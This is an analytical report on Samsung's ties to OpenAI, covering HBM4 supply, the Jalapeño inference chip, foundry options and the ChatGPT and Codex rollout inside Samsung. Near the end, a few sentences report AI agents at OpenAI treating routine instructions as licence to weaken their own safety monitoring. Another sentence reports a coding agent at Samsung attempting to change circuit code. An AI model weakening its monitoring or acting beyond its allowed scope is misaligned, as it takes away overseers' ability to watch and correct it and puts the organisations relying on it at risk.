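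### Orders and deliveries since the letter

The best evidence of a real order is still Hankyung's March 2026 report on HBM4 for OpenAI's first chip. Hankyung reported that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of 12-layer HBM4 in the second half of the year, according to Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026). This is far more specific than anything in the letter because it gives a product, a quantity, a period and the chip that will use the memory.

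Eight hundred million gigabits is 100 million gigabytes, which would equip about 350,000 processors with 288 gigabytes each, or about 460,000 with 216 gigabytes each. To make this much HBM4 in six months, Samsung would need about 22,000 wafers a month at the table's 768 gigabytes per wafer, or about 29,000 at the lower, scaled-down figure. That is about 3% of the 900,000.

The order would still be substantial for Samsung. TrendForce, citing Hankyung, puts Samsung's planned HBM4 output for 2026 at more than 5.5 billion gigabits, so OpenAI would take up to about 15% of it and be the third-largest customer, after Nvidia and AMD.

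There is reason for caution about the report because its sources are unnamed and "up to" could mean a much smaller quantity. Neither company confirmed it. By contrast, Samsung and AMD both acknowledged the memorandum on HBM4 they had signed the day before, though that was not a firm order either.

Later that month, Clubic wrote that OpenAI had never placed a real order. That was true of the letters of intent, which Clubic was discussing, but the article did not address the HBM4 report. Both accounts can be true if the HBM4 for OpenAI's chip comes under a separate contract, or if Samsung had planned the supply before receiving a binding order.

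Samsung and SK reported no new supply commitments after Altman visited Korea in October 2026, according to Infobae. Neither OpenAI nor Samsung has publicly confirmed an order or a delivery under the letter of intent.

Some Samsung memory may reach OpenAI inside other companies' processors. Much of the HBM that OpenAI needs comes this way, and the processor maker usually buys the memory. Reuters reported that Nvidia, which Samsung supplies with HBM, had agreed to provide OpenAI with data-centre chips shortly before the letter. SK Group hinted at this arrangement when it said that SK hynix would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy". If the 900,000 wafers include memory of this kind, Samsung could meet part of OpenAI's demand without selling to OpenAI directly.

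## OpenAI's own chip and what Samsung could make for it

Nvidia chooses the memory for the processors it sells to OpenAI. OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and the two companies choose its memory and foundry. Jalapeño and its successors are therefore Samsung's best chance of supplying parts made specifically for OpenAI.

Jalapeño only does inference, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, explained why the company designed the chip: "It was efficiency" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*). Electricity limits OpenAI's data centres more than money or floor space does, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). A chip that produces more tokens per watt lets the company serve more users from the same site.

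### Who makes Jalapeño

OpenAI planned the chip's architecture around its own models. Broadcom turned the plan into a circuit that a foundry can manufacture, and also supplies the network chips. Celestica, a Canadian electronics company, works on the boards and racks. OpenAI named these partners when it unveiled the chip in June 2026, but did not name the foundry. Reuters reported that the design had gone to TSMC, in a story that TechCentral republished as *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* gives the process as 3nm.

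| Part or task | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | OpenAI | Company announcement |
| Circuit implementation and network chips | Broadcom | Company announcement |
| Boards and racks | Celestica | Company announcement |
| Manufacture of the processor, 3nm | TSMC | Press and analysts |
| Packaging of processor and memory | TSMC | Press and analysts |
| HBM4 | Probably Samsung | Unnamed sources and an analysts' inference |

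### Design and memory

Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, which it can read at 15.4 terabytes a second, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at an engineering conference in August. Shan and colleagues calculate that each data pin carries about 10 gigabits a second, so a memory stack with 2,048 pins delivers about 2.56 terabytes a second. The chip therefore needs six stacks to reach 15.4 terabytes a second, and each must hold 36 gigabytes, the capacity of a stack of twelve 24-gigabit chips.

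Jalapeño has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing power than Nvidia's Rubin. It can perform up to 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, or about 870 for every byte it can read from memory. According to Shan and colleagues, Rubin's two compute dies reach 35 quadrillion operations a second and its eight memory stacks deliver about 19.7 terabytes a second, which is roughly 1,780 operations per byte. Memory is usually the limit in decode, so much of Rubin's extra computing power would go unused there.

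A chip's speed depends on how long data takes to reach the processor as well as on memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI therefore divided Jalapeño into 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of the HBM. On average, a core slice has 3.4 gigabytes of nearby memory, which it can read at about 240 gigabytes a second without competing with the other slices. A separate network on the chip carries the results that cores have to share.

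In return, the software has to place the weights and the key-value cache in the right slices beforehand. The cores also have to start fetching data before they need it, and a wrong guess wastes time. OpenAI uses Codex to search for arrangements that work well, which would be tedious for engineers to do by hand.

OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same Jalapeños, while some operators assign them to separate groups of chips. With separate groups, a sudden run of long prompts can overload the prefill chips while the decode chips have little to do, and the key-value cache has to cross the network between them. But Shan and colleagues point out that separate groups can be more efficient when demand is large and predictable.

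A rack holds 128 Jalapeños, and the network can join 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. Each rack and its neighbouring rack of host computers together draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, though the chip is rated at 700 watts.

### Performance against Nvidia

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell generation on three open-weight models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. It also completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

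These results have several limits. OpenAI divided the work by each chip's rated power, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the system. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to optimise for than agents' long, many-step conversations. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers.

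The main comparison also limited Nvidia's chips to generating one token at a time. Operators can speed them up by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. When OpenAI used this technique on Nvidia's GB300 running DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, and its lead in response time fell from 3.6 to 2.2 times, according to ServeTheHome.

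Rubin is the fairer comparison, because it also uses HBM4 and was reaching customers by August. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar. It did this without the guessing technique, so its results should improve further. Even if OpenAI's figures are somewhat flattering, the chip looks good enough to buy in large numbers.

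### The nine-month design and Ho's figures on AI

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the foundry. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the first RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle. OpenAI already had an architecture by then. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from when the first engineers were hired in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

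Both figures are short for the industry. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho put the usual time at 18 months to two years, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out.

AI was only part of the reason. Ho said the team had made "pragmatic trade-offs", such as avoiding stacked processors and optical connections inside the package. Broadcom also reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor*. OpenAI used the industry's standard software for the final checks before tape-out.

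Ho said at the Samsung AI Forum in Seoul on 30 September 2026 that AI agents had cut the area of the compute units by 8 to 10% compared with a design that engineers had already optimised (이, 2026). An AI model proposed a change to the hardware code, design tools measured its effect on power, speed and area, and the model tried again. Ho stressed that an AI-generated design was only a candidate and still had to pass standard verification (황, 2026).

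The saving applies to the compute units, so the whole chip shrank by less. It was still valuable because Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and smaller compute units left room for more of them.

Ho also said that agents had made one kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip, about 287 times faster. That figure does not include the speed of the original version, which could have been very slow. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's AI system starts with kernels that give correct results but are not yet tuned for speed, and then tunes them. A comparison with human experts is a better measure. OpenAI says AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' code.

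Some Korean coverage had suggested that Ho might use the forum to explain Kim's remark about joint chip production, but Ho does not mention any such plan in the accounts by 이 and 황.

### Deployment by December 2026

OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026. In August, it expected only a limited number of systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that shipments had started and that 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño should be deployed in 2027, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports. Tan also expected OpenAI to install more than five gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor, a forecast that runs through 2028 according to Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026).

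Shan and colleagues are more cautious about the timing. They report that production will rise gradually over 2027, with most of the year's output coming towards the end. They write that OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts.

On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That would be around 240,000 chips at 1.25 kilowatts each. SB Energy still had to borrow billions of dollars for the building, and lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. Reuters could not verify the report. Other sites are also under discussion.

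### HBM4 from Samsung

OpenAI has confirmed that Jalapeño uses HBM4 but has not named the supplier. The most specific claim remains Hankyung's March 2026 report that Samsung would be the only supplier. Shan and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, infer that the memory is "likely provided by Samsung". SBS's *오픈AI, 자체 칩 연내 투입…"삼성 HBM4 탑재 추정* repeats this inference and credits SemiAnalysis, so it adds no independent evidence.

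Hankyung described 12-layer HBM4, and the specifications OpenAI published five months later fit six stacks of it. This supports Hankyung's report a little, but 12 layers is a common height for HBM4, so a well-informed guess would have matched them too.

The reported quantity, enough for as many as 460,000 chips, is harder to reconcile with Jalapeño's schedule. That many chips would draw some 580 megawatts, but OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Perhaps Broadcom or OpenAI stocked up early because memory was scarce, or Samsung delivered much less than the maximum. The schedule could also have slipped after Hankyung published its report.

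It is also unclear who pays Samsung. In June, Tan told Reuters that Samsung and SK hynix supplied Broadcom with memory and that the cost of HBM reduced Broadcom's margins on custom chips. That suggests Broadcom buys the memory and sells OpenAI a finished product. But CRN, reporting on the September call, wrote that Broadcom "doesn't supply memory to customers". CRN may have meant the ordinary memory in the servers, or OpenAI may have taken over the purchasing. If Broadcom is the buyer, Samsung could supply the memory for every Jalapeño without a contract with OpenAI.

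Tan's forecasts allow an estimate of the business at stake. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would power about a million Jalapeños, or fewer if the figure includes cooling:

1,300,000 kW ÷ 1.25 kW = 1.04 million chips

1.04 million × 216 GB = 225 million GB of HBM4

At the earlier estimates of 576 to 768 gigabytes per wafer, Samsung would need 24,000 to 33,000 wafers a month to supply all of the HBM, or about 3 to 4% of the 900,000 wafers in the 2025 announcements. If OpenAI installed five gigawatts over two years and its later chips carried the same amount of memory, the HBM would take 47,000 to 63,000 wafers a month. OpenAI's own chips therefore explain only a small part of the 900,000.

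Jalapeño racks also need ordinary DRAM. According to Shan and colleagues, each rack of 128 chips has 16 host computers with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM apiece. That is 24 terabytes per rack, compared with about 28 terabytes of HBM. Samsung could sell ordinary memory to OpenAI's server builder even if another company supplied the HBM.

If Samsung supplies the HBM4, its foundry already contributes to Jalapeño, because it makes the six logic chips in each package that serve as the base dies of the memory stacks.

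### Which generation could move to Samsung's foundry

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* appeared on the day of Kim's press conference, before OpenAI Korea's correction. It took the remark to mean that, if the information was accurate, OpenAI would use both TSMC and Samsung Foundry, which would suggest "massive volume requirements".

OpenAI is unlikely to move to Samsung early, given the state of its later chips. According to SBS, Ho said in late August that the second generation should reach tape-out within months. Engineers lay out a chip for one particular manufacturing process, so OpenAI must have chosen the foundry by then. The talks that Kim described in September as long-term can hardly have been about the main version of that chip. Samsung would have had to win the order well before those talks, and there is no evidence that it did.

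Press reports have linked OpenAI's second-generation chip with A16, the TSMC process that follows its 2nm node. A16 supplies power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has confirmed the choice. If the reports are right, a Samsung version of the chip would need a major redesign, because Samsung's first 2nm processes deliver power from the front. Samsung has planned a 2nm process that delivers power from the back, SF2Z, for 2027.

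Samsung has a better chance with the third-generation chip. OpenAI was only starting on the concept in August. ServeTheHome describes the aim as fast, economical responses, with more use of the HBM bandwidth the system already has. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the timing of future chips would depend on the maturity of the technology, and that a chip only 2% better would not justify replacing a fleet. OpenAI could therefore wait to see how Samsung's process develops.

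### Packaging

TSMC packages Jalapeño using CoWoS, which places the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. The November 2025 tape-out covered this whole assembly as well as the main die, according to Shan and colleagues. Another company could not simply take over the packaging, because the layout of the base, the heat it must withstand and the positions of the contacts are part of the design.

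Samsung sells a similar technology, I-Cube. In 2024 it announced that it would make a 2nm AI chip for the Japanese company Preferred Networks and package it with I-Cube, so it does offer the complete service. The only connection so far between I-Cube and OpenAI is Samsung's general mention of packaging in October 2025. Samsung's new plant at Onyang is for packaging the HBM itself, so it isn't evidence of a further connection.

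Samsung would most plausibly package the chip as part of a larger order. If it made both the processor and the memory, it could also package them together, and OpenAI would not have to send Samsung's wafers to a competitor.

### The reported 2nm chip with Arm

An unconfirmed report in September 2026 described a 2nm chip, developed with Arm, the British designer of processor cores, to run AI on a phone or similar device. It would not be a successor to Jalapeño, because such a device runs on a battery and has room for only a small model, while Jalapeño draws hundreds of watts and works in groups of 128.

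OpenAI mentioned neither Arm nor a device chip in its June and August announcements, and the host computers in Jalapeño's racks use AMD processors. The report is therefore not evidence that Samsung will make OpenAI's data-centre chips. However, a small device chip would suit Samsung's foundry better because of yield.

### What a second foundry requires

Samsung cannot manufacture a chip from design files made for TSMC. The two foundries have different transistors, wiring layers and design rules, so engineers have to redo the physical design from a more abstract description of the chip. The work for a chip like Jalapeño would go roughly as follows.

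1. The team keeps the architecture and most of the RTL code, which do not depend on the foundry. It then translates the code into Samsung's library of basic circuits.

2. It replaces the blocks that specialists have tuned for TSMC's process, such as on-chip memory and the circuits that communicate with the HBM. Broadcom or another supplier may need to design new ones. Jalapeño's outside connections are on a separate small chip, which could stay at TSMC, but the link between the two chips would still need a Samsung version.

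3. Engineers place the circuits, route the wires and check the timing again. If Samsung's process fits fewer transistors into the same area, the design may no longer fit on a die that is already at the size limit. OpenAI would then have to remove some cores or split the die in two.

4. The team repeats the final checks and pays for a new set of masks, the patterned plates that print the circuits. The first wafers take months to come back.

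5. Engineers test the samples, fix faults and often order a revised version. Jalapeño itself needed one, which improved performance per watt by about 25%, according to Shan and colleagues.

6. OpenAI qualifies the chip with its memory and packaging, then tunes the software for any differences in speed.

International Business Strategies, a research firm, estimates that designing an advanced 2nm chip costs about $725 million, including software. A port costs less because the architecture already exists. If a port cost a third as much, or around $240 million, it would add $240 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million, which is affordable for an AI processor.

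Time and engineers are probably the scarcer resources. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025 and will not be in large-scale production until well into 2027. If a Samsung version taped out in mid-2027 and followed the same schedule, it would reach large-scale production in late 2028 or 2029. OpenAI should have a newer chip by then, so a second source for Jalapeño itself would make little sense.

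OpenAI could support two slightly different versions of the chip more easily than most customers could. Its kernels are tuned very closely to the hardware, which would normally make a second version a burden, but it could use Codex to retune them. OpenAI used Codex to bring three unfamiliar models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months.

### Why OpenAI might still want one

A second foundry protects a customer if an earthquake, a fire or a political crisis disrupts the first. This matters more with TSMC than with most suppliers because so much of its advanced production is in Taiwan. With two foundries, the customer can also bargain over price, and may get more chips when the first is full.

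Large companies have had two foundries make the same chip before. In 2015, Samsung and TSMC both made the A9 processor for Apple's iPhone 6s, and the two versions differed in size. Tesla planned to do the same with its AI5 chip. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2025 that the versions would differ slightly because each foundry translates a design into physical form in its own way, but that Tesla's software should work identically on both.

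Unlike TSMC, Samsung can also supply memory. HBM is scarce and Samsung's foundry needs customers, so Samsung could offer OpenAI more HBM, or better terms, in exchange for a processor order. There is no evidence of such an offer, but it would explain why discussions about memory might spread to processors.

A shortage of capacity at TSMC is a weaker reason to use Samsung than talk of massive volumes suggests. By the formula used earlier for memory chips, a wafer holds about 65 whole dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly Jalapeño's size. If half of them are usable, a million chips a year take about 2,700 wafers a month. The HBM for those chips takes around ten times as many wafers. Packaging could still limit TSMC's output, but Ho told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI was "in good shape" on supply after he and Altman had spent two years touring factories to ask for capacity. Tan said Broadcom could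 ship significantly more chips, but worried about whether customers' data centres would be ready.

### Whether Samsung Foundry could do the work

Samsung began mass production at 2nm in 2025 with the Exynos 2600, a phone processor it designed. Samsung does not publish yields, but Korean press reports late that year put its 2nm yield at 50 to 60%, up from around 30% early in the year. Such reports usually rely on unnamed sources.

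Even an accurate figure for a phone chip says little about a chip as large as Jalapeño. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any defect is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A die eight times as large has the small die's yield raised to the eighth power. A phone processor covers about 100 square millimetres, and Jalapeño's main die about 800.

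| Yield of a 100 mm² die | Share of 800 mm² dies without a defect |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The real loss would be smaller because Jalapeño has spare cores and memory channels, so OpenAI can switch off faulty ones and still use the chip. Part of a phone chip's reported loss may also come from dies that work but run too slowly. Still, a process that is good enough for phones can be far too expensive for a data-centre processor, and at a 60% yield Samsung would not be a serious rival to TSMC for this kind of chip. Samsung would have to show much higher yields than those reported in 2025, preferably on a large die.

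The best sign of confidence in Samsung is its contract with Tesla. In July 2025, Samsung disclosed an order worth $16.5 billion that runs until the end of 2033, and Musk said that Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, would make Tesla's AI6 chip. Samsung had planned to open the plant in 2024 but delayed it for lack of customers. The plant would appeal to OpenAI because it is in the United States, where most of Stargate is.

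Tesla's order also takes up capacity and, perhaps more importantly, the time of the engineers who have to raise the yield. A large factory could manage OpenAI's few thousand extra wafers a month, but adding them would be difficult while the plant is still starting up. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, could add to the demand. It confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into its own chip, according to Axios, and it has hired Clive Chan, a key engineer on Jalapeño. Samsung could make that chip too. An order from Anthropic would help prove Samsung's process but leave less room for OpenAI.

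Samsung is also reportedly turning to TSMC for the base dies in some of its memory for Nvidia. If the report is right, Samsung's memory business is getting logic chips from a competitor for its most demanding customer. Nvidia might have insisted on TSMC for its own reasons, and Samsung says its 4nm base dies have excellent yields. But the report would still make it harder for Samsung to persuade OpenAI to trust it with a whole processor.

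OpenAI could limit the risk by starting with a later generation of the chip that handles Jalapeño's outside connections. That chip is separate from the main die, so having Samsung make it would test the foundry without risking the processor itself.

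## ChatGPT and Codex at Samsung, from ban to company-wide use

Samsung is at most discussing making chips for OpenAI, but its employees already use OpenAI's software at work. In 2023, Samsung banned ChatGPT from the division that makes its phones. Three years later, it agreed to offer ChatGPT to everyone in that division and to all its other staff in Korea.

### The 2023 leak and the ban

In early 2023, Samsung let its engineers use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code. One engineer uploaded confidential code to check it for errors, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023). A German blog article, *Samsung rollt ChatGPT Enterprise und Codex aus*, adds that staff pasted in meeting notes. They used the public version of ChatGPT, so Samsung had no business contract with OpenAI covering the material.

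In a memo that Kim dates to 28 April 2023, Samsung told DX staff to stop using ChatGPT and the Google and Microsoft chatbots on computers, tablets or phones at work. They could still use them elsewhere, but could not enter company information or personal information related to their work. Fortune (2023) reported that offenders risked discipline, including dismissal.

Samsung worried that chatbot data was stored on outside servers, was hard to retrieve or delete, and might reach other users, according to a Bloomberg story in The Japan Times (2023). The last concern was realistic, since OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that a bug had shown parts of some users' conversations to other people, according to the internet company Cloudflare. In a Samsung survey that April, 65% of respondents considered such tools a security risk.

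Samsung's original restriction on outside AI was narrower than the total ban that later articles often describe. Samsung called it temporary and applied it to the DX division. Company officials told Kim that the chip division sharply limited the use of such tools but did not forbid them entirely. Samsung was not unusually cautious, since SK hynix and the steelmaker POSCO had already banned chatbots at work.

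### Gauss and the other in-house tools

Samsung built its own tools to replace the ones it had blocked. The best known is Gauss, a generative AI model. The chip division had its own DS Assistant for translation, code generation and company analysis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kyung Kye-hyun Samsung Electronics President "Samsung AI, Just Beginning..."*. In June 2025, DX began testing Cline, an open-source coding agent that Samsung had adapted to its security system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces AI Coding Assistant 'Cline' for Developers*.

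An in-house model avoids the 2023 problem because nobody outside the company receives the data. But this only works if employees use the model, and Gauss was not popular. Dong-Ilbo's *삼성 30년만의 대변혁* (2026) reports that some employees moved their work to personal phones, used a chatbot there and moved the result back to the company computer. The restrictions had made the original problem worse among these employees, because the data was now outside Samsung's systems, where the company could neither see nor delete it.

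Samsung concluded that using good outside services mattered as much for its competitiveness as developing its own, according to Dong-A Ilbo. In April and May 2026, it tried out ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with 2,500 employees. On 26 May, it announced that DX would open outside services to staff who had completed security training, 김 reports in *삼성전자, 챗GPT 업무에 쓴다…외부 AI 공식 도입*.

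### What the June 2026 agreement covers

DX staff got access to all three services on 12 June. OpenAI announced its agreement with Samsung Electronics on 21 June. The agreement covers every division in Korea but only DX abroad.

| Employees | Covered by the agreement? |
|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics in Korea, including chip staff | Yes |
| DX division outside Korea | Yes |
| Chip division outside Korea | No |
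| Other Samsung companies | No, though some have separate access |

The agreement therefore leaves out the chip staff at Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas. TechBriefly (2026) nevertheless describes a rollout across Samsung's "global workforce". The German article makes a different mistake, saying that the Korean staff get ChatGPT and DX gets Codex. According to OpenAI's announcement, both groups get both products.

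OpenAI called the deployment one of its largest, but gave no headcount, price or contract length. It promised only to make the products available, so employees with accounts would count towards the deployment's size even if they never used ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has to compete for these employees' time, because Samsung wants staff to choose the tool that suits each task. Industry observers see this as a way to avoid depending on one platform (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화*). Gauss also remains in use because Samsung has connected it to its internal systems (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*).

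Elsewhere in the group, Samsung SDS provides Anthropic's Claude Enterprise to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung affiliates. In the first weeks of Samsung SDS's own rollout, its staff exchanged more than a million messages with Claude, and nearly half of the active users started using Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex. Samsung could therefore shift much of its work away from OpenAI without introducing a new supplier.

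### How an enterprise version deals with the 2023 problem

Enterprise chatbots run on outside servers, as the public ones do. They differ mainly in the contract and in the controls the employer gets.

The most familiar worry is that AI companies can train later models on customers' conversations. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a stranger could, in principle, receive a piece of Samsung's code in an answer. ChatGPT Enterprise keeps customers' data out of training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Signs Successive ChatGPT Enterprise Supply Contracts*.

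According to the German article, OpenAI lets business customers control how long it keeps their prompts and answers, and signs a data-processing agreement with them. This addresses Samsung's complaint that it could not easily delete what its staff had uploaded, though Samsung still has to rely on OpenAI to carry out the deletion.

Access control lets administrators decide who has an account and withdraw it when someone leaves. Samsung also required security training before granting access.

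According to the commercial blog Enterprise DNA, ChatGPT Enterprise includes audit logs, which give the company a record of use, and dashboards that show patterns of use without revealing the content of conversations. Such dashboards protect employees' privacy, but a security team could not use them to identify a message that contained source code. The team would need to inspect the text itself, either before or after it leaves the company.

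OpenAI's announcement is much less specific. It mentions data protection, user and access management and security controls, but not how Samsung has set them. A Samsung official told Dong-A Ilbo in June that the company would buy the services under business contracts with separate security, and that it was still negotiating the details.

None of these controls would stop an engineer from pasting in the same code as in 2023. The code would still go to an outside server, where a software fault or a break-in could expose it. The March 2023 bug did not involve training, so a promise not to train on customer data would not protect against a similar one. Employees can still use private accounts on their own phones, though they have less reason to now that a good chatbot is available on their work computers.

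Even so, the enterprise version is a clear improvement on what Samsung had before. The company now has a contract it can enforce and accounts it can close. It also has some chance of finding out what happened after a mistake, which it did not have when employees used personal phones for this work.

Codex adds another kind of risk because it can change files and run programs as well as answer questions, so its mistakes can do harm before a person acts on them. At the Samsung AI Forum in September 2026, David Green of Amazon's cloud business recommended using the surrounding systems to control which data an agent can reach and what it can do, instead of relying on written instructions to the model (이, 2026).

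In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Giving agents to many thousands of employees creates more chances for such a misunderstanding, and most of those employees know far less about agents than OpenAI's staff do.

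### Rules for the chip division

Chip staff handle some of Korea's most closely protected information. Korean law restricts the transfer abroad of "national core technologies", meaning know-how whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Chipmakers also hold their customers' confidential designs.

Reports from June disagree about when the chip division got ChatGPT. TechBriefly says it opened there on 12 June, the same day as in DX, but Nam had written the day before that the division had no final schedule for outside AI services. Song (2026) reports in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'… Samsung, SK, LG* that the division was already using Claude and planned to add ChatGPT in June and Gemini by the end of the year. Song's timetable is the most convincing because Jeong's account of Claude Code at the chip division, discussed below, confirms that some of its staff had Claude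 by May, and Song still described ChatGPT as planned on 16 June. The agreement announced five days later covers chip staff in Korea.

Samsung promised detailed policies for different roles and a stronger security framework, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*, but it did not publish a list of data that employees may not enter or say whether chip staff need special approval. Engineers who tune a memory process probably face stricter rules than office staff in the same division because their work is more sensitive, but this is a guess.

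SK hynix has been more open about its approach. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in June that the company would introduce outside AI gradually, beginning with work unrelated to national core technologies. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, expected chipmakers to start in non-sensitive areas or to use encryption, access limits and private computing environments. Song's *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026), which includes Choi's comments, also reports that Samsung was recruiting more people to manage AI security.

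Samsung already uses outside AI for chip design, not only for emails and presentations. Its System LSI business, which designs processors, uses Claude Code for design and verification. In one incident there, the agent tried to change circuit code, so it must have been working close to real design files, though Samsung may run the tool in a private environment.

These reports concern Anthropic's software. Anthropic was among the partners that spoke at the chip division's own session on AI in semiconductor design and manufacturing at the Samsung AI Forum, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung hosts forum focused on agentic AI* (2026). Ho had given a keynote for OpenAI that morning, but Anthropic seems to have had a head start in the chip division.

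### Samsung SDS as reseller and security partner

Under the reseller agreement of December 2025, Samsung SDS sells ChatGPT Enterprise licences, helps customers set up and manage the product, and builds services on OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the models. The agreement gives OpenAI a local sales force with long experience of Korean corporate systems, and Samsung SDS gets consulting work that continues after the licence sale.

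Samsung SDS said it had signed more than ten customers by March 2026, including the metals producer Korea Zinc and the software company TmaxSoft. It later obtained the right to resell ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions. It also announced that it was seeking a contract with Korea National Open University, which has about 90,000 students and staff. That contract could bring more users than many corporate deals, though a university would probably pay much less per user.

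OpenAI did not say whether Samsung SDS was involved in the deal with Samsung Electronics. TechBriefly links the reseller agreement to Samsung's internal rollout, but *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* (Lee, 2026) describes OpenAI as supplying Samsung Electronics and mentions Samsung SDS only as another user of OpenAI's products.

Samsung SDS is also the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Harrison Kim of OpenAI Korea said at his September press conference, as 안 reports, that Samsung SDS and other Samsung companies will be the first private users of OpenAI's cybersecurity model, and that more companies will follow if this stage goes well. OpenAI deals with the Korean government separately, because public agencies need the technology for different purposes.

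A cautious start makes sense because a model that can find weaknesses in a company's network can help defenders repair them but could also help attackers. Samsung SDS runs IT systems for the group, so it can test the model on networks it knows and has permission to examine. Kim described the plan for the pilot but gave no results.

The Daybreak role brings Samsung SDS closer to OpenAI than an ordinary reseller would be, but it is not exclusive. Samsung SDS also has a strategic partnership with Anthropic, under which the two companies look for customers together and train engineers to install Claude. A Korean company that asks Samsung SDS for advice could end up with either OpenAI's or Anthropic's product.

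### Training 2,300 executives and then everyone else

Samsung trained its top executives first. About 50 presidents of Samsung companies attended a two-day "boot camp" in June 2026, where each had to present a plan for using AI. Samsung made the chief executives personally responsible for introducing AI in eight areas, from product development to customer service.

About 2,300 executives across the group were next to be trained. Dong-A Ilbo reports that their residential course lasted three days and two nights, with sessions running until 12 August. Senior executives had a further session in October, shortly before their meeting with Altman, where they practised turning scattered management documents into personal collections that an AI system could search.

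The schedule for training ordinary employees has slipped by two months, which is unremarkable for a group of this size. In June, Samsung planned to train everyone by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works*. By the end of October, the target was February 2027, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

Samsung has also begun to consider AI skills in employee evaluations. This should get more people to try the tools, but it makes usage figures harder to interpret. Employees who believe their manager expects them to use AI may use ChatGPT even for tasks they could do faster without it, which would raise usage without saving Samsung any time.

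### What the adoption figures measure

OpenAI said in September that the number of ChatGPT Enterprise users at Korean companies and institutions had grown about 28-fold in the year to the end of August 2026. It refused to give the absolute number, according to Reuters, so the increase could mean growth from 1,000 users to 28,000 or from 10,000 to 280,000.

The starting point was probably low. In August 2025, OpenAI had not yet officially opened its Seoul office, and Samsung SDS did not announce its reseller agreement until four months later. Samsung Electronics joined in June 2026, so it alone may account for much of the increase. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI is selling more accounts in Korea, but not that the accounts make anyone more productive.

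OpenAI also reported that weekly Codex users in Korea rose by nearly 800%, to almost nine times as many, between 1 February and the June announcement, but it again gave only the growth rate. Most of this growth came before Samsung's rollout, so it reflects wider Korean interest in Codex more than the effect of the Samsung deal.

Richard Ho gave more detailed numbers in his keynote at the Samsung AI Forum on 30 September 2026, where he also described the use of AI in designing Jalapeño. He told the audience that agents would let them do up to four times as much work and would not take their jobs.

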